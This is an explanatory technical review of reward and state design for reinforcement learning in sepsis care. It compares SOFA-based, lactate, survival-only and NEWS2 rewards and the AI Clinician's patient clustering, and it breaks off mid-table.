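# Reward design for reinforcement learning in sepsis care: discrete organ-failure scores and continuous alternatives

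## Sepsis, the SOFA score and learning from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by maximising a numerical reward. Since about 2016, researchers have applied it to sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, using the records of past patients in intensive care units (ICUs) to learn how much intravenous fluid and blood-pressure medication to give, and when. The reward is the program's only measure of success, so developers have to express in numbers how much better or worse a patient has become since the last decision. Many have taken those numbers from an existing clinical scale, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score.

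### Sepsis and its two most studied doses

The current definition of sepsis, set by a task force of 19 specialists in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), is life-threatening organ dysfunction that results from a dysregulated response to infection. Because no single test confirms the diagnosis, the task force added a working criterion of suspected infection together with an acute rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score. This rise is associated with an in-hospital mortality of roughly 10%. Septic shock is the most dangerous form of sepsis. Patients with septic shock need drugs to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or above and have a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L despite adequate fluid, and more than 40% of them die in hospital. The international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*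 (2026), reports about 49 million cases of sepsis worldwide each year.

Antibiotics and removal of the infected source treat the infection. The circulation also needs support, because blood vessels widen and leak, pressure falls and organs receive too little oxygen. Intravenous fluid refills the vessels, but any excess collects in the lungs and other tissues. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, narrow the vessels and raise the pressure, but at high doses they can cut off blood flow to the gut or the fingers. NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* lists fluids before vasopressors among the 2026 recommendations, while ICU Management & Practice (2026) describes a shift towards starting vasopressors earlier and fitting the dose to the patient. Clinicians must still judge at the bedside how much fluid to give first and how fast to raise or lower the drug. Raghu, Komorowski and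 colleagues (2017) chose these two treatments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* because the clinical literature gives little certainty about how to adjust them for individual patients, and because they matter so much to the outcome.

Clinicians revisit these decisions because a septic patient's condition can change within hours. The infection may spread or respond to antibiotics, and one failing organ strains others. Norepinephrine changes blood pressure within minutes and wears off as quickly, while much of the infused fluid leaks out of the vessels over the following hours. A dose that suited the patient at 08:00 may be wrong by noon, partly because of the earlier treatment's effects.

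### The SOFA score

SOFA grew out of a consensus meeting in 1994. According to Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), in *The SOFA score*, its designers wanted to describe the degree of organ dysfunction over time, in groups of patients or even in individuals. They did not set out to predict who would die, although they accepted that any such score must bear some relation to mortality. They chose the measurements and cut-offs by consensus. The score grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades, so the total runs from 0 to 24 and a higher total is worse. These are the thresholds as Singer and colleagues print them:

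| Organ system and measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration: PaO₂/FiO₂, mmHg | ≥400 | <400 | <300 | <200 with respiratory support | <100 with respiratory support |
| Coagulation: platelets, thousands per µL | ≥150 | <150 | <100 | <50 | <20 |
| Liver: bilirubin, mg/dL | <1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | >12.0 |
| Cardiovascular: mean arterial pressure (MAP), mmHg, or drug dose, µg/kg/min | MAP ≥70 | MAP <70 | Dopamine <5, or any dobutamine | Dopamine 5.1–15, or epinephrine ≤0.1, or norepinephrine ≤0.1 | Dopamine >15, or epinephrine >0.1, or norepinephrine >0.1 |
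| Central nervous system: Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | <6 |
| Kidneys: creatinine, mg/dL, or urine output | <1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or <500 mL/day | >5.0, or <200 mL/day |

PaO₂/FiO₂ is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and it falls as the lungs fail. The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3 to 15 (fully alert). In the cardiovascular row, grades 2 and above depend only on which drug the clinician is giving and at what dose, not on the patient's blood pressure.

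For example, a patient on a ventilator might have a PaO₂/FiO₂ of 180 (grade 3), platelets of 90 (2), bilirubin of 1.0 (0), norepinephrine at 0.08 µg/kg/min (3), a coma score of 14 (1) and creatinine of 2.1 (2). These grades add up to a SOFA score of 11.

The printed SOFA ranges have small gaps. For example, a bilirubin of exactly 12.0 mg/dL falls in neither grade 3 nor grade 4. The scoring rule from Lambden and colleagues gives zero points to a value that matches no row, so applied literally, it would mistakenly score this failing liver as healthy. Software that computes SOFA from hospital records therefore needs an explicit rule for such cases.

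Clinicians traditionally calculate the SOFA score on admission and then every 24 hours, using the worst value of each measure in that period. This suits a daily description of illness better than a program that makes a decision every four hours. If the developer keeps the 24-hour rule but recomputes the score at each step, a patient who comes off norepinephrine in the morning keeps the grade for it until the next day, which delays the effect of the improvement on the reward. Scoring each four-hour window separately removes the delay, but the result is not quite the score that the validation studies tested, and the daily urine limits need rescaling.

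A patient who dies has no further SOFA scores, which can distort comparisons. Lambden and colleagues cite CITRIS-ALI, a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis and acute lung injury. Mortality was lower in the treated group, but the primary outcome, the change in a modified SOFA score, showed no apparent trend. The score analysis excluded patients who died, which may have hidden a difference. A reward based only on SOFA changes would also fail to account for deaths, and designers usually add a separate reward for survival.

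### What SOFA-2 changed

The first revision of the score in almost 30 years appeared in October 2025. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, combined the judgement of 60 intensive-care experts with data on 3.34 million ICU admissions in nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems, the grades from 0 to 4, the total out of 24 and the worst value over 24 hours. The cut-offs and the treatment of modern organ support are different:

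| Organ system | Main changes in SOFA-2 |
|---|---|
| Brain | A coma score of 9 moves from grade 3 to grade 2; drug treatment for delirium counts for at least 1 point |
| Respiratory | PaO₂/FiO₂ limits for grades 1 to 4 become 300, 225, 150 and 75; high-flow nasal oxygen and non-invasive ventilation count as support; a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body scores 4 |
| Cardiovascular | The summed dose of norepinephrine and epinephrine sets the grade: up to 0.2 µg/kg/min scores 2, above 0.2 and up to 0.4 scores 3, above 0.4 scores 4; a further vasopressor or heart-stimulating drug raises a 2 or 3 by one grade; mechanical support of the heart scores 4 |
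| Liver | Grade 1 extends to a bilirubin of 3.0 mg/dL; the boundaries at 6 and 12 stay |
| Kidney | Grade 1 extends to a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL and grade 3 starts above 3.5; receiving or needing dialysis scores 4; urine limits now depend on body weight and start at grade 1 |
| Platelets | Grade 3 starts at 80 and grade 4 at 50, in place of 50 and 20 |

The patient who scored 11 above scores 9 under SOFA-2 with the same readings, because the lung and circulation grades each drop from 3 to 2. Among 289,000 patients in one American database, Ranzani and colleagues found the same total under both versions in 49%, a lower total under SOFA-2 in 40% and a higher one in 11%. SOFA-2 predicted death slightly better. If one picks at random a patient who died in the ICU and one who survived, SOFA-2 gives the higher score to the patient who died about 79% of the time (counting ties as half), compared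 with 77% for the old version.

SOFA-2 changes the thresholds between grades but still uses whole numbers, so a reward based on it would still change in steps. Its developers set the thresholds using data from the first day in the ICU and acknowledge that others may work better later in an illness, but a reward compares scores throughout the stay. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to calculate both versions side by side for a transition period. Reinforcement learning studies that used SOFA before the revision relied on the 1996 grades, and their rewards would be different under the new ones.

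### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The basic terms can be illustrated with a patient who, at 08:00, has a mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg, a lactate of 3.1 mmol/L and a SOFA score of 6. The *state* is the description of the patient that the program receives at that time, which includes these readings and any others the developer chooses. The *action* is the pair of doses for the next four hours, such as half a litre of fluid and a low rate of norepinephrine. The *reward* is the number that the designer assigns to the step, in this example the fall in the SOFA score. By noon the score has risen to 7, so the reward for the first step is −1. By 16:00 it has dropped to 5, so the reward for the second is +2. To keep the arithmetic short, the record ends one step later with the patient alive, for which the designer has set a reward of +10.

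The *return* is the sum of these rewards, with later ones multiplied by powers of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 it comes to

−1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.9.

A γ close to 1 gives survival days later nearly its full weight, and a smaller γ favours quick changes in the score.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *Q-function*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The 8.9 above is one patient's return, whereas Q averages over all the courses that could follow from the same state and doses. Once a program has accurate Q-values for the best policy, it recommends the doses with the highest Q in each state.

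Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out the equation from which programs learn these values:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. In words, a dose is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best dose that can follow. In the example the return from noon onwards is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and −1 + 0.9 × 11 gives 8.9 again. Q-learning, the standard algorithm, goes through many observed steps and each time moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards the right-hand side.

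The equation assumes that the state contains everything in the patient's history that affects what happens next. A state that includes today's blood pressure but not how much fluid the patient has already received would probably violate that assumption, and no choice of reward would fix this.

### Learning from records alone

In a game or a simulator, a reinforcement learning program learns by trying actions at random and observing the results. Riachi and colleagues note that trying out a policy on patients is infeasible or even unethical, and Singer and colleagues hold that neither animal models nor computer simulations can reproduce the diversity of septic patients. The program therefore has to learn from treatment that clinicians have already given, an approach called offline (or batch) reinforcement learning.

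Most of the records come from MIMIC, a family of public databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Raghu and colleagues used the third version, MIMIC-III, which gave them 17,898 patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria, of whom 2,315 died. They divided each patient's record, from up to 24 hours before the diagnosis until 48 hours after onset, into four-hour windows, giving at most 18 decisions per patient. For each drug they defined five levels, none and four quartiles of the doses in use, which gave 25 possible actions. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* describes the newer MIMIC-IV, which covers admissions between 2008 and 2022. Researchers who want data from outside Boston often use eICU, an open-access database from hundreds of American hospitals. Some of these hospitals did not report the use of vasopressors or similar drugs, so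 a program cannot learn vasopressor dosing from their records. Ranzani and colleagues had to exclude them, which left 72% of the patients.

Hospital records include only the treatments clinicians chose, so many combinations of state and dose have few examples or none. The Q-function still produces a value for those combinations. Some of these values will be too high by chance, and the maximum in the learning equation selects them and passes them back to earlier steps. A program that could experiment would try the dose and correct its estimate after a poor result, but a program learning offline can't, so the error remains. Riachi and colleagues cite work by Fujimoto's group showing that this extrapolation error arises even when the recorded decisions were optimal.

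Raghu and colleagues learned a policy that differed from physicians' practice for patients with SOFA scores above 15. They attributed this to the small number of such cases and advised against relying on the policy for these patients. Riachi and colleagues also discuss a sepsis policy that treated the sickest patients less aggressively. Gottesman and colleagues' explanation, which they cite, is that clinicians treat such patients intensively, so the records contain no cases from which a program could learn what happens when treatment is withheld.

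Two widely used algorithms keep the learned policy near recorded treatment. The version of batch-constrained Q-learning for a fixed list of doses estimates how often clinicians gave each dose to patients in a similar state. It excludes rare doses from both the recommendations and the maximum in the Q-learning update. Conservative Q-learning leaves every dose available but adds a training penalty that lowers the Q-values of doses that look attractive without support in the data and raises those of doses clinicians gave. Both algorithms have a setting that controls how strongly they keep the policy near recorded treatment. At the strictest settings, the policy resembles clinicians' practice almost regardless of the reward, so a fair comparison of two rewards has to hold this setting fixed.

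### State and reward are separate choices

Whole-number grades and fixed categories can enter such a system in two places. The state may be discrete, for example when the developer sorts all patients into a few hundred clusters and gives the program only the cluster number, or it may be a list of continuous readings. The reward may likewise move in steps, as SOFA does, or vary continuously. That gives four combinations:

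| | Stepped reward | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete state | Cluster number, with fixed rewards for survival and death | Cluster number, with a reward that follows each change in lactate |
| Continuous state | List of readings, with a reward for whole-point changes in SOFA | List of readings, with a reward from a smooth severity score |

With a discrete state, the program cannot distinguish between two patients in the same cluster and must recommend the same dose for both, however fine the reward. A stepped reward leaves the patients distinguishable but can assign the same number to unequal changes. For example, if mean arterial pressure falls from 69 to 55 mmHg in a patient on no vasopressor, the cardiovascular grade stays at 1. The fall therefore does not affect the cardiovascular part of a SOFA-based reward, although a continuous state records it in full. The program can still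 learn that the fall is dangerous, but only indirectly, from what happens to the patient later.

Published systems do not always fit a single cell. Komorowski and colleagues' 2018 sepsis system, as Riachi and colleagues describe it, belongs at the top left because it clustered patients and used a reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death. Raghu and colleagues' system belongs mainly at the bottom left because it used 48 features per time step, most of them continuous, and rewarded changes in the SOFA score. But its reward also included a smooth term for lactate, and the SOFA score was itself one of the 48 features. Raghu and colleagues introduced a continuous state, a neural network and a new reward all at once, so any difference between their policies and those from the earlier sepsis work they built on could come from any of the three.

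## Rewards built on SOFA and what its bins hide

Researchers have written most sepsis rewards by hand. Some depend only on survival and are given at the end of the record. Others add a reward at each step based on changes in SOFA, sometimes together with lactate, or on a bedside warning score called NEWS2. These designs assign very different rewards to the same clinical event, and those that use SOFA measure organ failure in its whole-number grades.

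### Survival as the only reward

Komorowski and colleagues give a reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death, and only at the last step. Riachi and colleagues consider such binary rewards simpler than SOFA-based ones and less prone to misspecification, since the designer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give a failing kidney. The designer must still choose which deaths to count. Komorowski and colleagues used death within 90 days. On clinical advice, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, changed this to death in hospital to tie the outcome more closely to the doses.

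This reward is simple, but it provides sparse feedback. A record of 18 four-hour steps contains 18 dosing decisions but only one informative reward. If the patient dies, the −100 counts against every decision in the record, good or bad, and only a comparison with many similar patients can show which ones mattered. According to Riachi and colleagues, sparse rewards make learning less efficient and estimates of a new policy's value more variable.

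A terminal reward also treats all survivors alike. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that two survivors can differ markedly in complications, recovery and long-term prognosis. Discounting does little to favour the faster recovery. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of +100 received 17 steps later is still worth 84.

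### The SOFA and lactate reward

Raghu and colleagues wanted feedback at every step, so they added a formula that compares the patient's condition at the start and end of each four-hour window:

r = −0.025 · U − 0.125 · (change in SOFA) − 2 · tanh(change in lactate).

U is 1 if the SOFA score is unchanged and above 0, and 0 otherwise. At the end of the record, the reward is +15 if the patient survived the ICU stay and −15 if the patient died.

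The middle term subtracts 0.125 from the reward for each point that SOFA rises and adds 0.125 for each point it falls. The last term likewise penalizes rises and rewards falls in lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues receive too little oxygen. The function tanh (hyperbolic tangent) stays close to its input for small changes and flattens out at 1 or −1 for large ones, so the lactate term always stays between −2 and 2. Raghu and colleagues added this cap because the largest lactate changes in their data were far bigger than the average one.

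The first term is a small penalty for lack of progress. Raghu and colleagues describe their reward as penalising high SOFA scores, but this penalty is the same for a patient who stays at 1 as for one who stays at 20. No other term depends on how high the score is.

Some worked cases show how the terms compare:

| What happens in one step | SOFA terms | Lactate term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA rises from 6 to 8, lactate stays at 3 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
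| SOFA stays at 6, lactate rises from 3 to 4 | −0.025 | −1.52 | −1.55 |
| SOFA falls from 8 to 6, lactate rises from 3 to 4 | +0.25 | −1.52 | −1.27 |
| SOFA rises from 6 to 7, lactate falls from 3.0 to 2.9 | −0.125 | +0.20 | +0.07 |

A rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate lowers the reward as much as a rise of about 12 SOFA points. In the last row, a fall of 0.1 in lactate, which could easily be ordinary variation between two blood samples, outweighs a one-grade worsening in organ failure. Whenever lactate changes, the continuous lactate term tends to determine the sign of the reward, even though the formula is usually described as a SOFA reward.

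Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of coefficients and chose these so that the step-by-step rewards would not outweigh the final reward of ±15. They give no clinical reason for weighting lactate so heavily against SOFA. The reward for any single step is well below 15, but the rewards can add up over a whole record. A fall in lactate from 10 to 2 in eight steps of 1 adds 12.2, which is close to the 15 for surviving.

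Because of the cap, lactate can rise and return to its starting value yet produce a positive net reward. Suppose lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump gives a reward of −2.0 and the four falls give a total of 6.1, so the net reward is about 4.1 even though lactate is back at 2. The SOFA term doesn't have this problem, because its rises and falls cancel exactly (apart from discounting).

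Later researchers have often reused the formula unchanged. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) uses the same three coefficients and the same ±15, but its printed formula also applies the lactate coefficient to the SOFA change. Anyone who programmed it as printed would give each point of SOFA change 16 times its original weight. Tan and colleagues compare their own method with a "SOFA-lactate" reward that has a different first term, a penalty proportional to the tanh of the number of organs graded above 0. Since tanh(2) is 0.96, this term penalizes a patient with two mildly affected organs nearly as much as one with six failing organs. Two studies that report results for the SOFA-lactate reward may therefore have trained on different reward values.

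### Rewarding the level as well as the change

Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment*, dropped lactate and put the level of SOFA into the formula:

r = −0.25 · tanh(SOFA − 6) − 0.2 · (change in SOFA),

where the first term uses the score at the start of the step. (The paper's labels for the two weights do not match its formula, and this is the natural reading.) A patient at SOFA 3 earns about 0.25 per step from the first term, one at 5 earns 0.19, one at 6 earns nothing and one at 7 pays 0.19. From 9 upwards the charge is practically constant at 0.25. The term therefore acts almost like a yes-or-no test of whether the score is below 6. Although tanh is a smooth function, its input here is a whole number, so the result still moves in steps.

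Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on earlier research into SOFA and mortality. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) reuse the reward in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* and justify the cut-off on the grounds that mortality rises sharply once the score exceeds 6. The mean SOFA score was 6.3 in one MIMIC-III sepsis cohort that Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*, so the cut-off falls near the middle of that cohort.

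Huang and colleagues' formula contains no separate reward for survival. On its own, a penalty for each step above SOFA 6 can make immediate death score better than continued illness. A patient who stays at SOFA 12 for ten more steps loses 2.5, while one who dies immediately loses nothing further.

Other groups reward only the change in SOFA and add a value for the outcome. Wu and colleagues give 0.6 per point, with ±24 for survival or death within 90 days. In *TECM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) study heparin doses for patients with sepsis after surgery. They give 1 per point and set the last reward before a death to −15. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a system that uses the same approach outside sepsis, with 0.3 per point and ±50 for the outcome at 28 days.

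To compare these weights, one can ask how many SOFA points are worth as much as the difference between survival and death, leaving discounting aside:

| Reward | Value of one SOFA point | Survival and death | SOFA points equal to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | 0.125 | +15 and −15 | 240 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.6 | +24 and −24 | 80 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | no bonus, and −15 | 15 |
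| *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* | 0.3 | +50 and −50 | 333 |

The SOFA scale has 24 points, and in three of these designs even the largest possible improvement cannot make up for a death. In Liu and colleagues' design, an improvement of more than 15 points could, although few patients have scores high enough to drop by that much. Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that their reward is based only on survival and SOFA, and they hope to design a better one with expert advice.

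### NEWS2

Hospital staff use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) to spot patients who are getting worse. It gives points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, up to a total of 20. It needs no blood tests, so staff can update it more often than SOFA.

Luo and colleagues rescale the total to run from 0 to 1 and use it as a cost at every step:

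r = −(rescaled NEWS2), with a further −1 at the end if the patient dies.

They based the reward on NEWS2 partly because recent clinical studies suggest that it may have advantages over SOFA in managing sepsis, and partly because this avoids separate weights for different components. They treat the rescaled score as a probability of death, but rescaling alone cannot make it one, because a total of 10 becomes 0.5 regardless of how many patients with that score actually die.

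Omitting weights also hides a choice about how bad death is. A patient with a NEWS2 of 7 receives −0.35 per step, so three steps lower the total more than death does. A patient who survives 18 steps at that score gets a total of −6.3, while one who dies after three steps at that score gets −2.05, which is the better result under this reward.

NEWS2 is also a stepped score, with bands for each vital sign. It does not count vasopressors, so a patient whose blood pressure is normal only because of high-dose norepinephrine still scores 0 points for blood pressure, as a healthy person would.

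Luo and colleagues trained several algorithms on the same MIMIC-III records under the survival-only, SOFA-lactate and NEWS2 rewards. They then counted how often each method performed best across nine measures. On the full test set, a plain deep Q-network performed best most often under NEWS2, and conservative Q-learning did so under the survival-only reward. Under the SOFA-lactate reward, a model that imitated clinicians performed best more often than any reinforcement learning algorithm. Many of these measures evaluate a policy using the same reward that trained it, so the results do not show which reward is best for patients. However, a finding that one algorithm outperforms another in sepsis may hold for only one reward.

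### Three ways in which SOFA loses information

A bin is a range of readings that share one grade. SOFA converts readings from six organ systems into grades and adds them up, which loses information about changes within a bin, the size of changes that cross a boundary, and which organ changed. A smoother score can preserve the first two kinds of information, but adding the organ scores together still hides which organ changed.

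SOFA does not register changes inside a bin. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with platelet counts, in thousands per µL. Counts of 149 and 102 both score 1, while a count of 99 scores 2. Suppose a patient's platelets fall from 149 to 102 in one step and to 99 in the next, and nothing else changes. The Raghu formula penalizes the first fall by 0.025, its standard penalty for an unchanged score, and the second by 0.125, although the first fall is nearly 16 times as large. SOFA-2 keeps these two platelet boundaries, so it would give the same scores.

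Similarly, if PaO₂/FiO₂ falls from 195 to 105 in a patient on a ventilator, the lungs have lost almost half of their remaining ability to take up oxygen, but the SOFA respiratory grade stays at 3. A further fall from 105 to 98 raises it to 4. SOFA-2 has a boundary at 150, so its grade would change with the larger fall, but it would stay the same for a fall from 145 to 80, because new cut-offs only change which large falls go unrecorded.

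The worst bins are the open-ended ones. Once a ventilated patient's PaO₂/FiO₂ is below 100, or platelets are below 20 × 10³/µL, the organ has reached grade 4, the maximum, and further decline in that measure can't affect the reward, even though it is most dangerous in these patients.

A patient whose platelet count goes from 101 to 99, then 102, then 98 is effectively stable, but the SOFA grade goes 1, 2, 1, 2 because the cutoff is 100. The Raghu formula turns these changes in grade into rewards of −0.125, +0.125 and −0.125. A program that learns from a few such steps could attribute the changes to the doses, when they reflect only where the cutoff lies.

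With enough data, many of these errors average out. If patients' platelet counts are spread evenly across a bin 50 units wide and every count falls by 5, one patient in ten crosses the boundary and worsens by a full grade, while the other nine show no change. The average change is 0.1 of a grade, the same as a straight-line score would give each patient. But the standard deviation of the change in the stepped score is 0.3, three times the average. Estimating that average to within a tenth of its value (one standard error) therefore takes about 900 patients, and sepsis records rarely contain 900 similar patients who received the same dose. In the open-ended bins, averaging does not help because nobody crosses a boundary.

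**Opposite changes in two organs.** Suppose a ventilated patient's PaO₂/FiO₂ improves from 190 to 210 while creatinine rises from 1.9 to 3.3 mg/dL. The lung grade falls from 3 to 2 and the kidney grade rises from 1 to 2, so the SOFA total stays the same. The Raghu formula subtracts 0.025, as it would if nothing had changed. A continuous version such as cxSOFA would show a net worsening, because the lung gain is only a small part of a grade and the kidney loss is most of one. Equal and opposite changes would still cancel, because cxSOFA also adds up the organ scores.

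SOFA grades six organs on five levels each, which allows 15,625 combinations, but reduces them to 25 totals. For example, 1,686 combinations add up to 11. Treating combinations with the same total as equal assumes that a grade means the same in every organ, and evidence on sepsis subgroups gives reason to doubt this. *Unsupervised phenotyping of sepsis using nonnegative matrix factorization of temporal trends* describes two groups of patients with similar average SOFA scores on their first day in intensive care. In one, mainly the kidneys and circulation were failing, and the scores improved slowly over the week. In the other, the nervous system contributed an unusually large share of the score, and the scores improved fastest of all the groups.

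A reward that uses only the total SOFA score discards the individual organ scores, but the state can still include them. Liu and colleagues use such a reward and give their neural networks the six organ scores separately.

### How often the score moves

If SOFA rarely changes within four hours, a reward for its changes is nearly as sparse as a reward for survival. Figures on the share of unchanged steps are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from daily scores in *Describing organ dysfunction in the intensive care unit*, a study of 20,000 patients with all kinds of critical illness. It gives the average change in SOFA per day over the first week, which can be divided by six for a four-hour step:

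| Patients | Change per day | Change per four-hour step |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, SOFA above 11 on admission | −1.02 | −0.17 |
| Survivors, SOFA of 11 or less | −0.47 | −0.08 |
| Non-survivors, SOFA above 11 on admission | −0.52 | −0.09 |
| Non-survivors, SOFA of 11 or less | −0.13 | −0.02 |

If the less sick survivors' scores only ever fell, one point at a time, they would change in about one step out of 13. The true rate is probably higher because rises and falls cancel out in the average. Even so, many steps probably show no change.

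In the Raghu formula, the SOFA part of the reward can be negative for a patient who is recovering at a normal pace. A typical survivor in the less sick group improves by 0.47 points per day, which adds about 0.06 a day to the reward. Each unchanged step subtracts 0.025, so the penalties exceed the gains if more than about 40% of steps are unchanged.

Shorter windows do not solve this, because they spread the same patient's SOFA changes over more steps, so a larger share of steps has no change to reward. Wu and colleagues did find that shorter windows gave higher expected returns and faster learning when they compared windows of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours, although the 1-hour and 2-hour data had many missing values. They attribute the gain to finer changes in the state.

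### The case for SOFA

Despite these losses, SOFA has advantages as a basis for a reward. Clinicians know it and use it to define sepsis, so a doctor can check a patient's chart to see why a step received its reward. A learned reward with hundreds of parameters can't be checked this way. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds simulated treatment tasks from MIMIC-III, bases its sepsis reward on SOFA because the score is clinically interpretable and suits step-by-step evaluation better than a terminal outcome alone. However, its reward smooths the jumps between SOFA's discrete values.

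Developers can also compute SOFA from ordinary hospital records without asking experts to label anything, but those records can be incomplete. Liu and colleagues filled the gaps they could, then had to discard every time window that still lacked a necessary measurement.

The most important argument for SOFA-based rewards is that changes in SOFA are associated with survival. *Patterns and early evolution of organ failure in the intensive care unit* followed a cohort that included 1,144 patients with sepsis. Among patients whose score improved or stayed the same over the first 24 hours, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 24.5% of those whose score rose. The figures for the second day were similar, at 20.7% and 24.1%. *Application of the Sepsis-3 criteria to describe sepsis epidemiology*, which uses intensive-care data from Amsterdam, found that scores improved in patients who survived a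 sepsis episode and worsened in those who died. *Analysis of the correlation between the longitudinal trajectory of SOFA scores* cites earlier work in which the difference between two SOFA scores predicted the outcome of sepsis at 28 days.

This is good evidence that SOFA changes are associated with outcome, but the association is weak for individual patients. Three quarters of the patients whose score rose on the first day still left hospital alive. In the study of 20,000 patients, non-survivors who were very ill on admission improved slightly faster on average than survivors who were less ill. A reward based only on SOFA changes would have given those non-survivors more per day on average, partly because their scores had further to fall. All these studies measure change over a day or longer, whereas the reward uses four-hour changes.

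SOFA can disagree with the other signals too. *Prognostic Value of Severity Score Change for Septic Shock* reports measurements from 165 patients at arrival in the emergency room and at departure. Median SOFA rose from 8 to 9, while median lactate fell from 2.8 to 2.0 mmol/L and the median original NEWS fell from 9 to 6. For a patient who followed these medians in a single step, Wu and colleagues' reward would be −0.6 and the Raghu formula would give +1.2, so one would penalize the same treatment that the other would reinforce. The fall in lactate was not statistically significant across the group, and SOFA may have risen partly because doctors had started vasopressors, which the score counts as worse organ function.

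Tan and colleagues offer a direct comparison. They added up each reward over every patient's record in a MIMIC-IV test and correlated the totals with what happened to the patients:

| Reward | Death in hospital | Days free of organ support in the first week | Time until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.12 |

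The correlations with death are partly circular because all three rewards include a term for it, so the other two columns are more informative. A reward that tracks recovery well should correlate positively with days free of organ support and negatively with the duration of shock. The SOFA-lactate reward did slightly worse than survival alone on both, even though its extra terms are meant to capture the patient's intermediate progress.

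## Patient clusters and continuous patient states

A reinforcement learning system can lose information before it computes any reward, when the developer turns a patient's readings into a state. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known example, the AI Clinician, which sorts patients into 750 clusters and recommends one pair of doses for each. Later systems use the readings themselves, or a neural network's summary of the patient's history.

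### How the AI Clinician works

Komorowski and colleagues developed the system on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a second American database. They built it in six steps:

1. They extracted 48 variables for each patient, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, the SOFA score and fluid balance. They cut each record into four-hour windows covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis.
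2. They grouped the windows with k-means clustering. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the data, assigns each window to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the groups settle. They chose 750 clusters and added two end states, one for survival and one for death.
3. They used the usual grid of 25 dose combinations. Its top level starts at 530 mL per four hours for fluid and at 0.45 µg/kg/min for vasopressors.
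4. For each cluster and action, they counted which clusters the patients had moved to by the next window, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out actions that clinicians had chosen fewer than five times in a cluster.
5. They set the survival-only reward of +100 or −100 at 90 days, with a discount factor of 0.99.
6. They found the best policy by policy iteration. This method starts with an arbitrary policy, calculates the value of every cluster under it, switches each cluster to the action with the highest Q-value and repeats until no action changes.

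The number of clusters was a compromise, and Komorowski and colleagues avoided using more than 1,000 because many would have been nearly empty. The 13,666 training admissions lasted about 14 windows on average, so a typical cluster contains about 260 windows, or about ten for each of the 25 actions. They also repeated the procedure 500 times with different random samples of patients and kept the policy with the best worst-case estimate (the highest lower confidence bound).

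The chosen policy gives less fluid than clinicians did and uses vasopressors more often (30% of the time in the test database, compared with 17% for clinicians). In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) call the system a proof of concept that is far from ready for clinical use. Other groups have used much the same design. For example, in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) clustered patients from 14 Pennsylvania hospitals using 38 variables and also rewarded 90-day survival.

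### What a cluster hides

K-means compares patients by their overall distance across all variables. Two patients with similar values for most variables can therefore share a cluster even if they differ greatly in the one that should decide their treatment. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two randomly chosen patients averages 96, or 2 for each of the 48 variables. Two patients who differ by two standard deviations in fluid balance and match on everything else have a squared distance of only 4.

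Suppose a cluster contains 400 patients with low blood pressure and raised lactate. Half of them have received little fluid and need more. The other half already have excess fluid in their lungs and do better with norepinephrine alone. Their chances of survival are:

| Patients | More fluid | Norepinephrine alone |
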